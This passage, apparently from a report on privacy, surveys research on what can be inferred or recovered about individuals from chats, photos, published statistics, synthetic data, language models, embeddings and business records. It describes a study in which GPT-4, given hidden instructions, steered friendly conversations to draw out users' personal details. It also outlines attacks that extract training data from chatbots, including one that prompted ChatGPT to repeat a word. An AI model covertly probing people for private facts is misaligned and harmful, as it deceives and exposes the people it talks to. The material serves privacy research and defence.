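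The researchers first removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion. Llama-3.3-70B then inferred three attributes from the remaining messages. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Each score is an average across groups, weighted by group size.

| Attribute | Llama-3.3-70B | Always naming the largest group | Program trained on simple features |
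|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

For at least half of the users whose country or gender the language model inferred correctly, it needed only the first 5 percent of their history. Age was much harder to infer, and the model did only slightly better than the simpler program.

The country result is less surprising than it looks. Brazilians were identifiable mostly because they wrote in Portuguese. The paper's introduction says that software removed place names and other named entities, but its methods section describes using that software only for a separate count. Place names such as Lagos or Karachi may therefore have remained in the messages.

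A group of 212 Indian users also gave their income, religion and voting preference. Income and voting preference were the hardest to infer, with F1 scores of 0.56 and 0.52 from the chats. Income was easier to infer from Google searches, with a score of 0.62.

A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play a friendly companion with hidden instructions to find out each user's age, sex and home location. It got 59 percent of these right. But GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions to keep these facts secret, so the figure is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

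In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki and Tahara, 2026), 15 Japanese ChatGPT subscribers rated what GPT-5.2 had inferred about them from their past conversations. They rated 80 percent of its inferences about their interests as correct or nearly correct, but only 45 percent of those about their families. These percentages are rough because the sample is so small, and the study has no baseline.

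The model often declined to infer a user's age or place of origin, but it described the personality of all 15 users, including seven for whom it could cite no stated facts about personality. Other evidence suggests that models are bad at inferring personality. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and a Llama model tried to predict people's questionnaire answers from conversations. For all three models, the correlation between predicted and actual answers about being outgoing was about zero. Most people will find a vague, pleasant description of their character accurate, so users' approval is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about them.

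### Photographs

Phones often store GPS coordinates in photo files. Deleting the coordinates removes the explicit location, but *GeoCloak* (2026) points out that everything visible in the picture remains.

For *Not Where You Think* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues gathered 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, with no location data, famous landmarks or other direct giveaways. They had models list the visible clues in each photo, then narrow the location from region to street. This table shows how many photos each model placed within a given distance of where they were taken.

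| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Cost per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 25.7% | 58.5% | $0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.0% | 48.4% | $0.12 |

Half of Gemini-3-Flash's location estimates were off by less than 25 km. An estimate within 1 km of the true location reveals the neighbourhood, though usually not the house. Climate, vegetation and terrain were enough for a rough estimate, while precise estimates tended to depend on small, distinctive details.

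Guessing the same place every time could not locate more than a handful of the photos to within 1 km, because they were taken around the world. At 25 km, always naming one Californian city might have got some right, because 97 of the photos came from a collection limited to California. All but 46 of the photos came from existing research collections, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

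Older tests of photo location have a different flaw. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, found that specialised programs located photos partly by recognising the photographer. In one widely used benchmark, 98 percent of the test photos came from people whose other photos were in the training data. When the researchers removed that overlap, the share of photos that one leading program placed in the right country fell from 73 to 47 percent. Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, two general models which do not use that training data, moved up to first and second place. Earlier rankings had therefore understated how capable general models were. People who have posted many photos with locations attached are also at risk, because a program may locate their next one by recognising their camera and habits.

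Pictures can reveal personal traits as well as location. A photo of a desk or kitchen may show medicine, a religious object or a child's drawing. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) found that models could infer the traits of an image's owner when the clues did not come from people in the picture, and that more capable models did better.

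*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) compares models with people, using fictional profiles that combine posts and pictures. On average, human participants got 36 percent of 12 attributes right, and every model did better. For occupation, Google's Gemini scored 92 percent and people scored 55 percent. The participants were judging fictional people whose lives were unfamiliar to them, so they might do better with people from their own town or profession.

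### When the inference is wrong

In Zaman and Garimella's study, Llama-3.3-70B's errors followed a pattern. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men. It correctly identified only 53 percent of the Pakistani users as Pakistani, and often classified the others as American or British. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in that age group. In its explanations, the model treated technical questions as a sign of a man or a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and current interests as a sign of youth. These explanations match the mistakes, though a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

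A stereotype can raise a model's average score while making it consistently wrong about the people who don't fit. About two-thirds of the users were men, so guessing "man" whenever someone asks about Linux may well improve the overall score, but it misclassifies female programmers every time they ask. If several companies use the same model, they will all make the same mistake about the same person.

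People lose privacy when a model correctly infers something about them. If the inference is wrong, they may miss a job advert, pay more for a loan or have to answer an employer's questions about an illness they don't have. They usually can't correct the mistake, because they don't know about the inference. If they do find out, the obvious way to disprove it is to reveal the truth, which they may also have wanted to keep private.

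A model's confidence offers limited protection against wrong inferences. GPT-4 rated its confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 98 percent of the inferences in Du and colleagues' Reddit profiles. The researchers checked a sample and judged every inference in it correct, but they had only the users' posts to go by, so a case like the father with the open window would mislead them as easily as it would mislead the model.

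Errors are most numerous when a trait is rare. Take 1,000 men from Kosinski and colleagues' study, of whom 43 are gay. A score of 88 percent is roughly what a model would get if it could flag 80 percent of the gay men at the price of flagging 20 percent of the straight ones:

correctly flagged = 43 × 0.80 ≈ 34

wrongly flagged = 957 × 0.20 ≈ 191

Precision is then only 15 percent. Kosinski and colleagues warned that even an incorrect prediction could threaten someone's freedom or life. If police in a country that punishes homosexuality used such a list, all 225 men on it would be in danger.

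## What can be recovered from statistics, synthetic data and trained models?

In the EDPB's salary example, a company's published pay total for its engineers and an internal report on five of the six together revealed the sixth salary. If each salary is an unknown, the two totals are equations, in euros:

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆ = 550,000

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ = 480,000

Subtracting the second from the first gives s₆ = 70,000. The other five salaries stay hidden because a single equation covers all of them. The EDPB adds that the published total fails its No Inference criterion only for people who can access the internal report. If the company makes that report public, the total fails for everyone.

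### Many tables, many equations

A publisher can't prevent this just by withholding any figure that differs from another by only one person. Suppose a firm has three engineers, A, B and C, and publishes only totals for pairs: A and B earn €150,000, B and C earn €170,000, and A and C earn €160,000. These totals add up to €480,000 and count each engineer twice, so the three together earn €240,000. Subtracting each pair's total from €240,000 gives the third engineer's salary, which is €70,000 for A, €80,000 for B and €90,000 for C. Each published total is an equation, and with enough independent equations, only one set of salaries fits them all.

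Counts of people reveal more about individuals than sums of money do, because each person's value can only be 0 or 1. If a table reports that three out of three people in a group have a criminal record, that one count determines all three values.

The publisher could instead make every figure slightly wrong. *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) analyzes how large the errors must be to protect privacy. In its model, a database holds one yes-or-no fact about each of n people, and an office reports how many people in any chosen group have a "yes", with an error of at most E. An attacker collects the answers for every possible group and looks for a list of yeses and noes that fits them all to within E. Any such list is wrong about at most 4E people.

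The proof starts with the people whom the list wrongly marks "yes". The true count for that group is zero, while the list's count is the size of the group. Both must lie within E of the same published answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument shows that the list wrongly marks at most 2E people "no". With 1,000 people and answers off by up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 people right.

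A database of 1,000 people contains 2^1000 possible groups, too many for anyone to ask about them all. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that an attacker with ordinary computing power can recover nearly the whole database from random questions if the errors in the answers are much smaller than √n, which is 100 for 10,000 people. The number of questions needed grows only a little faster than n. Publishing too many statistics too accurately therefore reveals nearly all the data. To prevent this, the office must answer fewer questions or answer them less accurately. The same limit applies whether the errors come from rounding or random noise.

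### One person in a pool of DNA

Membership inference only has to establish whether a person's data is in a dataset, which is much less than reconstructing whole records. The best-known case comes from genetics. Researchers studying a disease compare patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome. They used to publish how common each genetic variant was among the patients, assuming that an average over hundreds or thousands of people could not expose any of them.

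Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that it could. The attacker needs the target's own genetic profile and the variant frequencies in a similar reference population. At each position the attacker calculates

score = |target − reference population| − |target − study group|

Suppose both of the target's copies of a gene carry a variant, which makes the target's value 1. The variant's frequency is 0.30 in the reference population and 0.31 in the study group. The score is 0.70 − 0.69 = 0.01, so the target is slightly closer to the study group. A difference this small at one position could easily be chance, since one person in a study of 1,000 can change a frequency by at most 0.001. But if the target was in the study, the scores are positive on average, and over hundreds of thousands of positions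 their total can be distinguished from chance. Homer and colleagues could detect a person who had contributed less than 0.1 percent of the DNA in a mixture.

Detecting someone among the patients also reveals their diagnosis. The US National Institutes of Health took such pooled statistics off its public websites in 2008.

The attacker must already have the target's DNA profile and a reference population whose ancestry is similar to the study group's. Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009) found in *Needles in the Haystack* that when assumptions like the one about ancestry fail, the method wrongly flags many more people than its statistics imply, including relatives of participants. In 2018 the institutes made most of the pooled results public again, except for studies they considered sensitive. The results were no harder to attack than before, but the institutes had decided that the benefit to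 research outweighed a fairly small risk.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, which may have over 1,000 residents or only one. To protect privacy, the Bureau had swapped some households' records between places before it made the tables. It considered the swapped file of 308.7 million individual records too risky to release but assumed that tables made from it were safe.

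Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), most of them current or former Census Bureau employees, tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They used a commercial solver to search for individual records that would add up to every figure in 34 sets of published tables. Each record consisted of a person's block, sex, age, race and Hispanic origin.

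In the smallest blocks, this can be done without a computer. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table shows that the resident was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, 12 of them black and 4 white. Only one set of 16 records fits the block's tables of age and sex by race. Anyone who knew that a man in his late sixties lived there could learn that he had been recorded as white.

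The solver finds one set of records that fits, but there may be others. Abowd and colleagues therefore calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. They found that 70 percent of the inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one solution. An outsider can identify these blocks by doing the same calculation. For the whole country, at most 20.1 percent of the rebuilt records could differ from the swapped file.

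Both results are based on ages grouped into 38 bands, such as 30 to 34. With these bands, 91.9 percent of the rebuilt records matched people's original answers, but only 46.6 percent matched when exact ages were used.

The rebuilt records had no names, so the researchers linked them to commercial databases that listed names, addresses, sexes and dates of birth. Of the 286.7 million people in those databases, 166.1 million matched a rebuilt record. The race and ethnicity in that record agreed with the person's census answers in 68.5 million cases, which is 41 percent of the matches and 24 percent of the people in the databases. Many of the commercial addresses were wrong or outdated. When the researchers used addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself, 208.5 million matches were correct, or 78 percent.

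### The dispute over the census attack

Ruggles and Van Riper (2022), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, compared an earlier version of this work to a clinical trial without a control group. They simulated random records and concluded that chance alone would produce most of the reported matches. Abowd and colleagues object that this simulation inflates the match rate by letting one record match many others.

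The critics are right about the national totals, though. Using the commercial data, an attacker who ignores the reconstructed records and assigns everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block gets 76.3 million people right, compared with 68.5 million for the reconstruction. This works because most Americans live among people of their own race and ethnicity. The 68.5 million figure is therefore almost no help in measuring how much the census tables leaked.

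Another objection, made in Muralidhar's *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022), is that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and each assigns different identities to the records. *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer, 2023) makes the related point that a rebuilt record still has to be tied to a person. The calculation of how far solutions can differ answers the 2022 objection for the 97 million people in blocks with only one solution, if the attacker needs only age bands. It doesn't answer it for exact ages, and for the remaining 211 million people it only limits the error.

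The Bureau's best evidence comes from people who differ from their neighbours. In blocks with only one solution, Abowd and colleagues identified 3.4 million residents who were the only person of their sex and age band in the block and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one there. If such a person's record were removed from the census, the census tables would contain no matching record, so this comes close to the D and D′ test. The table shows what an attacker with accurate names, addresses and ages could learn about these residents. The last row gives the results for an attacker who guesses at random in proportion to the makeup of the block.

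| Protection applied to the 2010 data | People linked | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping, as used in 2010 | 2,418,000 | 2,301,000 | 95% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 3,194,000 | 3,111,000 | 97% |
| Swapping 50% of households | 2,014,000 | 1,568,000 | 78% |
| Random noise, as used in 2020 | 671,000 | 147,000 | 22% |
| No reconstruction, guessing only | 2,418,000 | 488,000 | 20% |

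Always guessing the most common answer would be right for only 2.5 percent of the people linked. I doubt the gap between 2.5 and 95 percent could come from anything except their own census forms.

The 95 percent figure still slightly overstates the attack's success. It covers only the 2.4 million people the attacker could link, out of 3.4 million, so recall was 68 percent. The researchers also chose these people by looking at their confidential answers. A real attacker would have to choose them from the rebuilt records, some of which look unusual only because the Bureau had swapped in a household from elsewhere.

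Race is often no secret, and Abowd and colleagues used it mainly as an illustration. They note that other census tables could expose a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or a home with more occupants than the lease allows, but they didn't test this.

### The 2026 ban on noise

For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau replaced swapping with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the statistics. The change made the published figures less accurate, as the Bureau acknowledged, and angered many people who used them.

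On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion" from all new statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must prefer coarsening (rounding figures or grouping them into broader categories) and may suppress figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 method. The Bureau is still legally required to keep census answers confidential.

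The order gives no reason for the ban. North Carolina's state budget office (NC OSBM, 2026) reports that Bureau officials have since said publicly that noise erodes trust because the techniques are hard to explain. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, predicts that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or very unsafe. That may overstate the problem for national figures, which coarsening hardly harms. For small areas, the prediction follows fairly directly from Dinur and Nissim's result, because without noise the Bureau has to publish fewer or coarser tables, or let outsiders rebuild more of the records. The Census Bureau accepts that the permitted methods can reduce detail for small places and groups.

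The ban has already disrupted the American Community Survey, the Bureau's largest household survey. In August the Bureau indefinitely postponed the survey's 2025 one-year results, and The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, called the delay a direct result of the order. In early December the Census Bureau (2026) was working towards publishing the survey's five-year estimates in January 2027. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that Bureau leaders told statisticians in August that they were not discontinuing any products. The Bureau plans to move the survey fully to permitted methods by 2029. It also plans to show trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027, and until then nobody outside the Bureau can test whether its new tables resist reconstruction.

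### Synthetic data

A publisher can also release synthetic records. A program learns the patterns in a real dataset and generates new rows that follow them. Hospitals and banks often present such data as anonymous because no row belongs to a real person.

Synthetic data can still reveal information about the real people whose records were used to train the generator. If a hospital file includes one 97-year-old with a rare blood disease, and the synthetic file also contains a very old patient with that disease, the generator probably got the combination from her record. To test whether her record was used, an attacker can train many generators on data similar to the hospital's, half of them with her record and half without. The attacker then trains a second program to tell the two kinds of output apart and runs it on the synthetic file that the hospital released. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso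 (2022) used attacks of this kind in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* and found that synthetic data often failed to protect outliers, and that it was hard to predict which records a given generator would expose.

Publishers of synthetic data commonly check for leaks by measuring how close each synthetic record is to the nearest real record used in training, then doing the same with real records that the generator never saw. The data passes if it is no closer to the training records than to the others. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) attacked datasets from older generators and newer diffusion models that had passed such checks. Many were highly vulnerable to membership inference, and the distance scores gave almost no indication of the actual risk.

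The distance between synthetic and real records is a poor guide to privacy because a generator can leak a record without copying it. For example, a generator might add 20 kilograms to every patient's weight and change nothing else. Its records would be some distance from the real ones, but anyone who spotted the pattern could subtract the 20 kilograms and recover the real records. Averages also hide the few people whose records are most exposed.

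Privacy checks on synthetic data can even help an attacker. Some commercial tools report privacy scores every time a user generates synthetic data, and don't limit how often the user can do so. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, used those scores to adjust their guesses until a score showed that a guess matched a real record. They reconstructed at least 78 percent of the outliers in the training data.

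In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) trained language models on private documents and had them write synthetic ones. An attacker who saw only the synthetic documents could infer, better than by chance, which private documents had been in the training set. Documents that began in an ordinary way and then turned unusual were easier to identify than the strangest documents, because a model rarely writes anything like the latter.

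Synthetic data can still be anonymous. SYNTHIA's *Navigating the Grey Zone*, a 2026 interview with two researchers at the assurance company DNV, argues that it very often is under EU law, depending on how it was generated and who holds other information about the people in the source data. The EDPB draft applies the same No Inference criterion to synthetic data as to AI models.

### Text that models memorise

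A language model is a file of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted to predict text. Anyone who can download the file or query the model has access to something computed from the training data, much as a reader of census tables sees figures computed from individual census responses.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability. Of these, 604 were word-for-word copies of its training data, and some included people's names, phone numbers and addresses. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when the text occurred more often in training, and when the attacker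 supplies more of the preceding text.

Training a chatbot to answer as an assistant makes it much less likely to recite its training data, but the memorised text can remain in the model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually switched to other text, some of it copied from the web. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, including personal contact details. OpenAI has since blocked that prompt.

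Most training text can't be in the model, because there isn't room. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the estimate holds at that size, then

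capacity = 8 billion × 3.6 ≈ 29 billion bits

capacity per token = 29 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits

A model can retain little of the average training sentence and still memorise a particular person's details. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, which is the capacity of roughly nine parameters. Whether the model memorises the number depends on whether training gave it unusual weight, usually through repetition. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that memorisation of books was similarly uneven. Most models had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely.

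### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference attacks on language models usually judge whether a text was in the training data by how well the model predicts it, since a model tends to predict text better if it was trained on it. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several such attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters. In most settings the attacks barely beat guessing. One reason is that large models are typically trained on each passage only about once, among a vast number of others. Another is that much text outside the training data overlaps heavily with text in it. Some earlier attacks succeeded because the researchers had compared older articles from the training data with newer articles outside it, so an attack could score well by recognising the date.

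Weak attacks might explain the earlier poor results. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility with the most powerful known method, which compares the target model with many others trained with and without each text. The attack worked better than guessing on models of up to a billion parameters. But under realistic training conditions, when given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack picked out the training text less than 70 percent of the time.

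An outsider usually can't prove that one ordinary post was in a large model's training data. The risk is greater when a hospital trains a model on a few thousand of its own letters and repeats them several times during training, because membership inference tends to succeed under those conditions.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Many companies convert documents into embeddings, the lists of numbers that the Hacker News attack used to find similar people, and store the embeddings in a searchable database. The numbers look meaningless, so a company might assume that it can share them, or keep them after deleting the documents.

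In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) turned text embeddings back into words. Their program guesses the text, then repeatedly corrects the guess by comparing its embedding with the original one. It recovered 92 percent of short passages (32 tokens) exactly, and 89 percent of patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

The method works less well on long texts, and the attacker must be able to run the same embedding model. The second limitation now matters less. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one without seeing any of the original texts. The translation lost detail, but enough remained to infer sensitive facts about the documents. A stolen database of embeddings is therefore better treated as a stolen set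 of documents.

### Is a trained model personal data?

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that a language model contains no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns these into mathematical relationships, and the authority held that no token or parameter relates to an individual. It argued that output naming someone doesn't prove the model stored the fact, because the model could have produced the words by coincidence. It also considered extraction attacks too laborious to count as means reasonably likely to be used. On this view, people can still assert their rights over what users type in and what the model produces, but not over the model itself.

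The EDPB took a different position that December in its Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case. For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that a user obtains such data through queries, even by accident. Both assessments must take into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. A model built to produce information about people in its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is not anonymous.

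Hamburg's argument about tokens is its weakest. Compression also breaks text into fragments that mean nothing on their own, but a compressed medical record is not anonymous, because what matters under the GDPR is what someone can recover. The argument about effort is stronger, since most people's details probably can't be extracted from most models. But the effort required depends on the model and the attacks available at the time, and a $200 attack on the most widely used chatbot is hard to call laborious. This variation favours the EDPB's case-by-case test over a general rule.

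Two courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law, though neither ruled on what counts as personal data. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that an image model did not store copies of the pictures it was trained on.

If a model is personal data, a company that only downloads and runs it may become a controller, and people can ask for their data to be erased from the parameters, which is technically difficult. In Hamburg's view, unlawful training doesn't affect whether others may use the model later. Under the Opinion, it doesn't affect later use if the developer has made the model genuinely anonymous. Otherwise the regulator looks at the circumstances, including whether the company deploying the model checked how the developer had trained it.

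Developers who claim that a model is anonymous are expected to document how they chose and filtered its training data, and how well it resisted attacks such as membership inference, extraction and reconstruction. For large models, the results of such tests are hard to interpret. A membership test that finds nothing may only show that the test is weak, and ChatGPT seemed to reproduce very little of its training data until someone asked it to repeat a word.

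## What do business and machine records reveal about individuals?

Census tables and language models are built from records about people, but business and machine data usually describes a thing, such as a van, a meter or a sale, and may never mention a person. This data can still reveal a good deal about someone if only one person owns or uses the thing.

When a delivery company has one owner, one van and no employees, its profit is the owner's income and the van's location records show the owner's movements. If the owner works from home and lives alone, the electricity meter shows roughly when they get up.

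How much a business or machine record reveals about an individual depends on how many people's activity it reflects. The taxi positions in the EDPB's draft guidelines reveal a driver's breaks because only one person drives a cab at a time. If several drivers share the cab, a firm also needs the rota to work out whose breaks they were. A firm can learn almost nothing about any one driver from the average fuel use of 500 lorries.

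The same applies to phones and computers. In another of the EDPB's examples, several websites send an advertising company a record of the pages each visitor viewed and a code based on the visitor's device, but no names or email addresses. The company can recognise the device on each site and choose adverts for whoever is using it. The EDPB therefore considers that person identifiable, even though the code describes a machine.

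### The vehicle number in *Scania*

EU law requires vehicle manufacturers to give independent repairers, parts dealers and technical publishers the information they need for repairs and maintenance. The truck maker Scania refused to include vehicle identification numbers, the unique codes that manufacturers assign to vehicles. It argued that these numbers are always personal data, according to Clifford Chance's *ECJ rules on vehicle data sharing obligations and GDPR* (2023). A German association of parts dealers sued Scania in Cologne, and the court there referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

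The Court ruled in November 2023 that the number is not personal in itself. It becomes personal data for a repairer who can reasonably connect it with a human being, for example through the registration certificate, which shows the number and the holder's name. If the certificate leads only to a company, the number isn't personal data on that ground. When the number is personal for the repairer, it is also indirectly personal for the manufacturer that supplies it, according to the passage quoted in datenrecht.ch's *ECJ in the case of Scania (Case C‑319/22)*. Scania had to share the numbers either way, because the Court held that the duty to share them was compatible with the GDPR.

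The EDPB takes the case to mean that, in general, if a company is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the people behind it, the data is personal for that transfer and indirectly for the company too. A manufacturer therefore can't determine whether its machine logs are personal data by checking only its own databases. Data about a machine can also be personal even if a company owns the machine. For example, a haulage firm's rota shows who was driving its lorry.

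### Payments and purchases

*Unique in the Shopping Mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) examined three months of card payments by 1.1 million people, with the names removed. The shop and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90 percent of them. Knowing roughly what each purchase cost raised the risk of reidentification by 22 percent on average.

A colleague who goes out for lunch with someone all week could easily learn four such facts. If that colleague obtained the file, they could find the person's record and read the rest of it, including payments to pharmacies, clinics and bars. The study measured uniqueness by counting matches, much like the same group's work on phone locations, and didn't identify anyone by name.

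The most famous story about purchase records is less well documented. In *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, a New York Times Magazine article, Charles Duhigg (2012) described how a statistician at the American retailer Target worked out what pregnant women buy. The statistician used about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, to give each shopper a pregnancy score. Duhigg also told of a father near Minneapolis who complained that Target had sent his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes, then apologised when he learned that she was pregnant.

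The statistician described the score, so it probably existed. The father's story came from an employee whom Duhigg did not name, and it doesn't establish whether Target sent the coupons because of the score or as part of an ordinary mailing. Target told Duhigg that almost all his statements contained inaccurate information but did not list the errors. The 87 percent chance of pregnancy that writers sometimes cite when repeating the story was Duhigg's figure for a shopper he had made up. Target never published the model's precision or recall. Even if the story is true, one correct guess doesn't show how many women who weren't pregnant got the same coupons.

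### Meter readings and location tracks

How much an electricity meter reveals depends on how often it records. A 3-kilowatt kettle that runs for three minutes uses

3 kW × 0.05 hours = 0.15 kWh

If a meter records power every second, a kettle shows up as a sudden jump of 3,000 watts, so anyone reading the data can tell when someone used it. A half-hourly reading combines the kettle's 0.15 kWh with the electricity used by the fridge, lights and heating, so the kettle is hard to pick out. But even half-hourly readings show when a household gets up, goes to bed or leaves for a week.

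Beckel, Sadamori and colleagues (2014), in *Revealing Household Characteristics from Smart Meter Data*, used half-hourly meter readings from 4,232 Irish households to predict facts about the residents and their homes. Their program was more than 70 percent accurate for many characteristics and more than 80 percent for some. These figures are impressive only if always guessing the most common answer would be right much less often.

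Location tracks from phone apps are more revealing because they usually contain both a home and a workplace. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Golle and Partridge (2009) calculated how many American workers share the same home and work locations. If both locations are known to the census block, the median worker shares them with nobody. The median group grows to 21 people with the larger census tract and 34,980 with the county. Even if an app company blurs locations to the tract, an address list and a staff directory may therefore be enough to name the person.

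### Large models trained on behaviour

All these results come from counting or fairly small statistical models. Companies now also train large neural networks on sequences of payments or sensor readings, much as they train language models on sequences of words.

The clearest evidence about individuals comes from wearables. In *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025), Erturk and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained a model on everyday measures such as steps and walking pace, using more than 2.5 billion hours of data from 162,000 people, and tested it on 57 health-related tasks. When they combined it with a model of a smartwatch's raw pulse signal, the combination scored 92 percent for detecting pregnancy on the measure that Kosinski and colleagues used for Facebook Likes, where guessing scores 50 percent.

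That is a strong result, but most of the people it flagged in an ordinary population would not be pregnant. A score of 92 percent is roughly what a model gets if it can flag 84 percent of pregnant wearers at the price of flagging 16 percent of the others. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 wearers are pregnant:

correctly flagged = 20 × 0.84 ≈ 17

wrongly flagged = 980 × 0.16 ≈ 157

Precision is about 10 percent. This may be good enough for sending coupons, but an employer who acted on it would usually be wrong.

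There is little evidence on how well large models can infer sensitive traits from payment records. Researchers at Visa trained *TransactionGPT* (2025) on billions of card transactions. It classified transactions better than a model the company already used, and it predicted cardholders' future purchases better than other methods. These results suggest that the model has learned people's habits, but the tasks were commercial and didn't measure how well it could infer an illness or a religion.

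Most of the evidence on what telecoms records reveal about individuals still comes from older methods. In *Predicting Poverty and Wealth from Mobile Phone Metadata*, Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015) surveyed 856 mobile phone users in Rwanda and predicted their wealth from their call records. The correlation between predicted and reported wealth was 0.68, so the records accounted for about 46 percent of the variation. A large model might do better, but showing this would require a test on the same people.

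Language models could matter even if they predict people's traits no more accurately than earlier methods, because they don't need to learn from customers whose traits are already known. For example, a language model could recognise the name of a fertility clinic or a debt adviser in a bank statement without special training.

### Google's search logs

Google's search logs are also business records, and each entry shows what someone typed, which results Google displayed and what they clicked. Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law from 2022, requires Google to share these records with rival search engines after anonymising the personal data in them. Google handles about 90 percent of searches in Europe, so its rivals see far fewer of the unusual queries that a search engine needs to learn from.

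Google first offered a dataset in March 2024. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. Over 13 months, between 80 and 90 percent of queries each come from a single user, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, a review of the European Commission's published reasoning. According to slides from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), the threshold removed more than 99 percent of distinct queries and 42 percent of all searches. Only one company licensed the dataset, and it acquired just a small sample.

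In April 2026 the Commission proposed testing each part of a search query instead of the whole query. Software would split each query into names, addresses, phone numbers and single words, and Google would share the query only if more than 50 signed-in users had searched for each part. PPC Land reports that this would remove just 10 to 20 percent of distinct queries.

Many queries survive because most rare searches combine common words in unusual ways. Google objected that such combinations can identify people. The query "midwife at st annes hospital drink driving appeal" would probably pass because thousands of people search for each of those words, yet it may describe only one midwife. The query doesn't show whether she typed it or someone else did, such as a neighbour or a reporter.

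That uncertainty matters because the Commission requires Google to anonymise only the person who typed the query. A person named in someone else's query remains identifiable, so recipients must follow the GDPR when they handle the data, which is unusual for a dataset the law calls anonymised.

### How unique are clicks?

The EDPB sent the Commission its comments on the draft on 5 May 2026, and they became public in September. Rijo (2026) reported in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the EDPB called the click data "highly unique" and suggested adding noise to it.

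Clicks become distinctive very quickly. Someone who opens three of ten results can do so in 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 different orders and combinations. If the time spent on each falls into one of five bands, there are

720 × 5³ = 90,000 possible patterns

A hundred people who type the same query could easily each leave a different pattern of clicks. But to identify the person behind a pattern, an attacker would need another record of the same clicks, perhaps from a browser extension.

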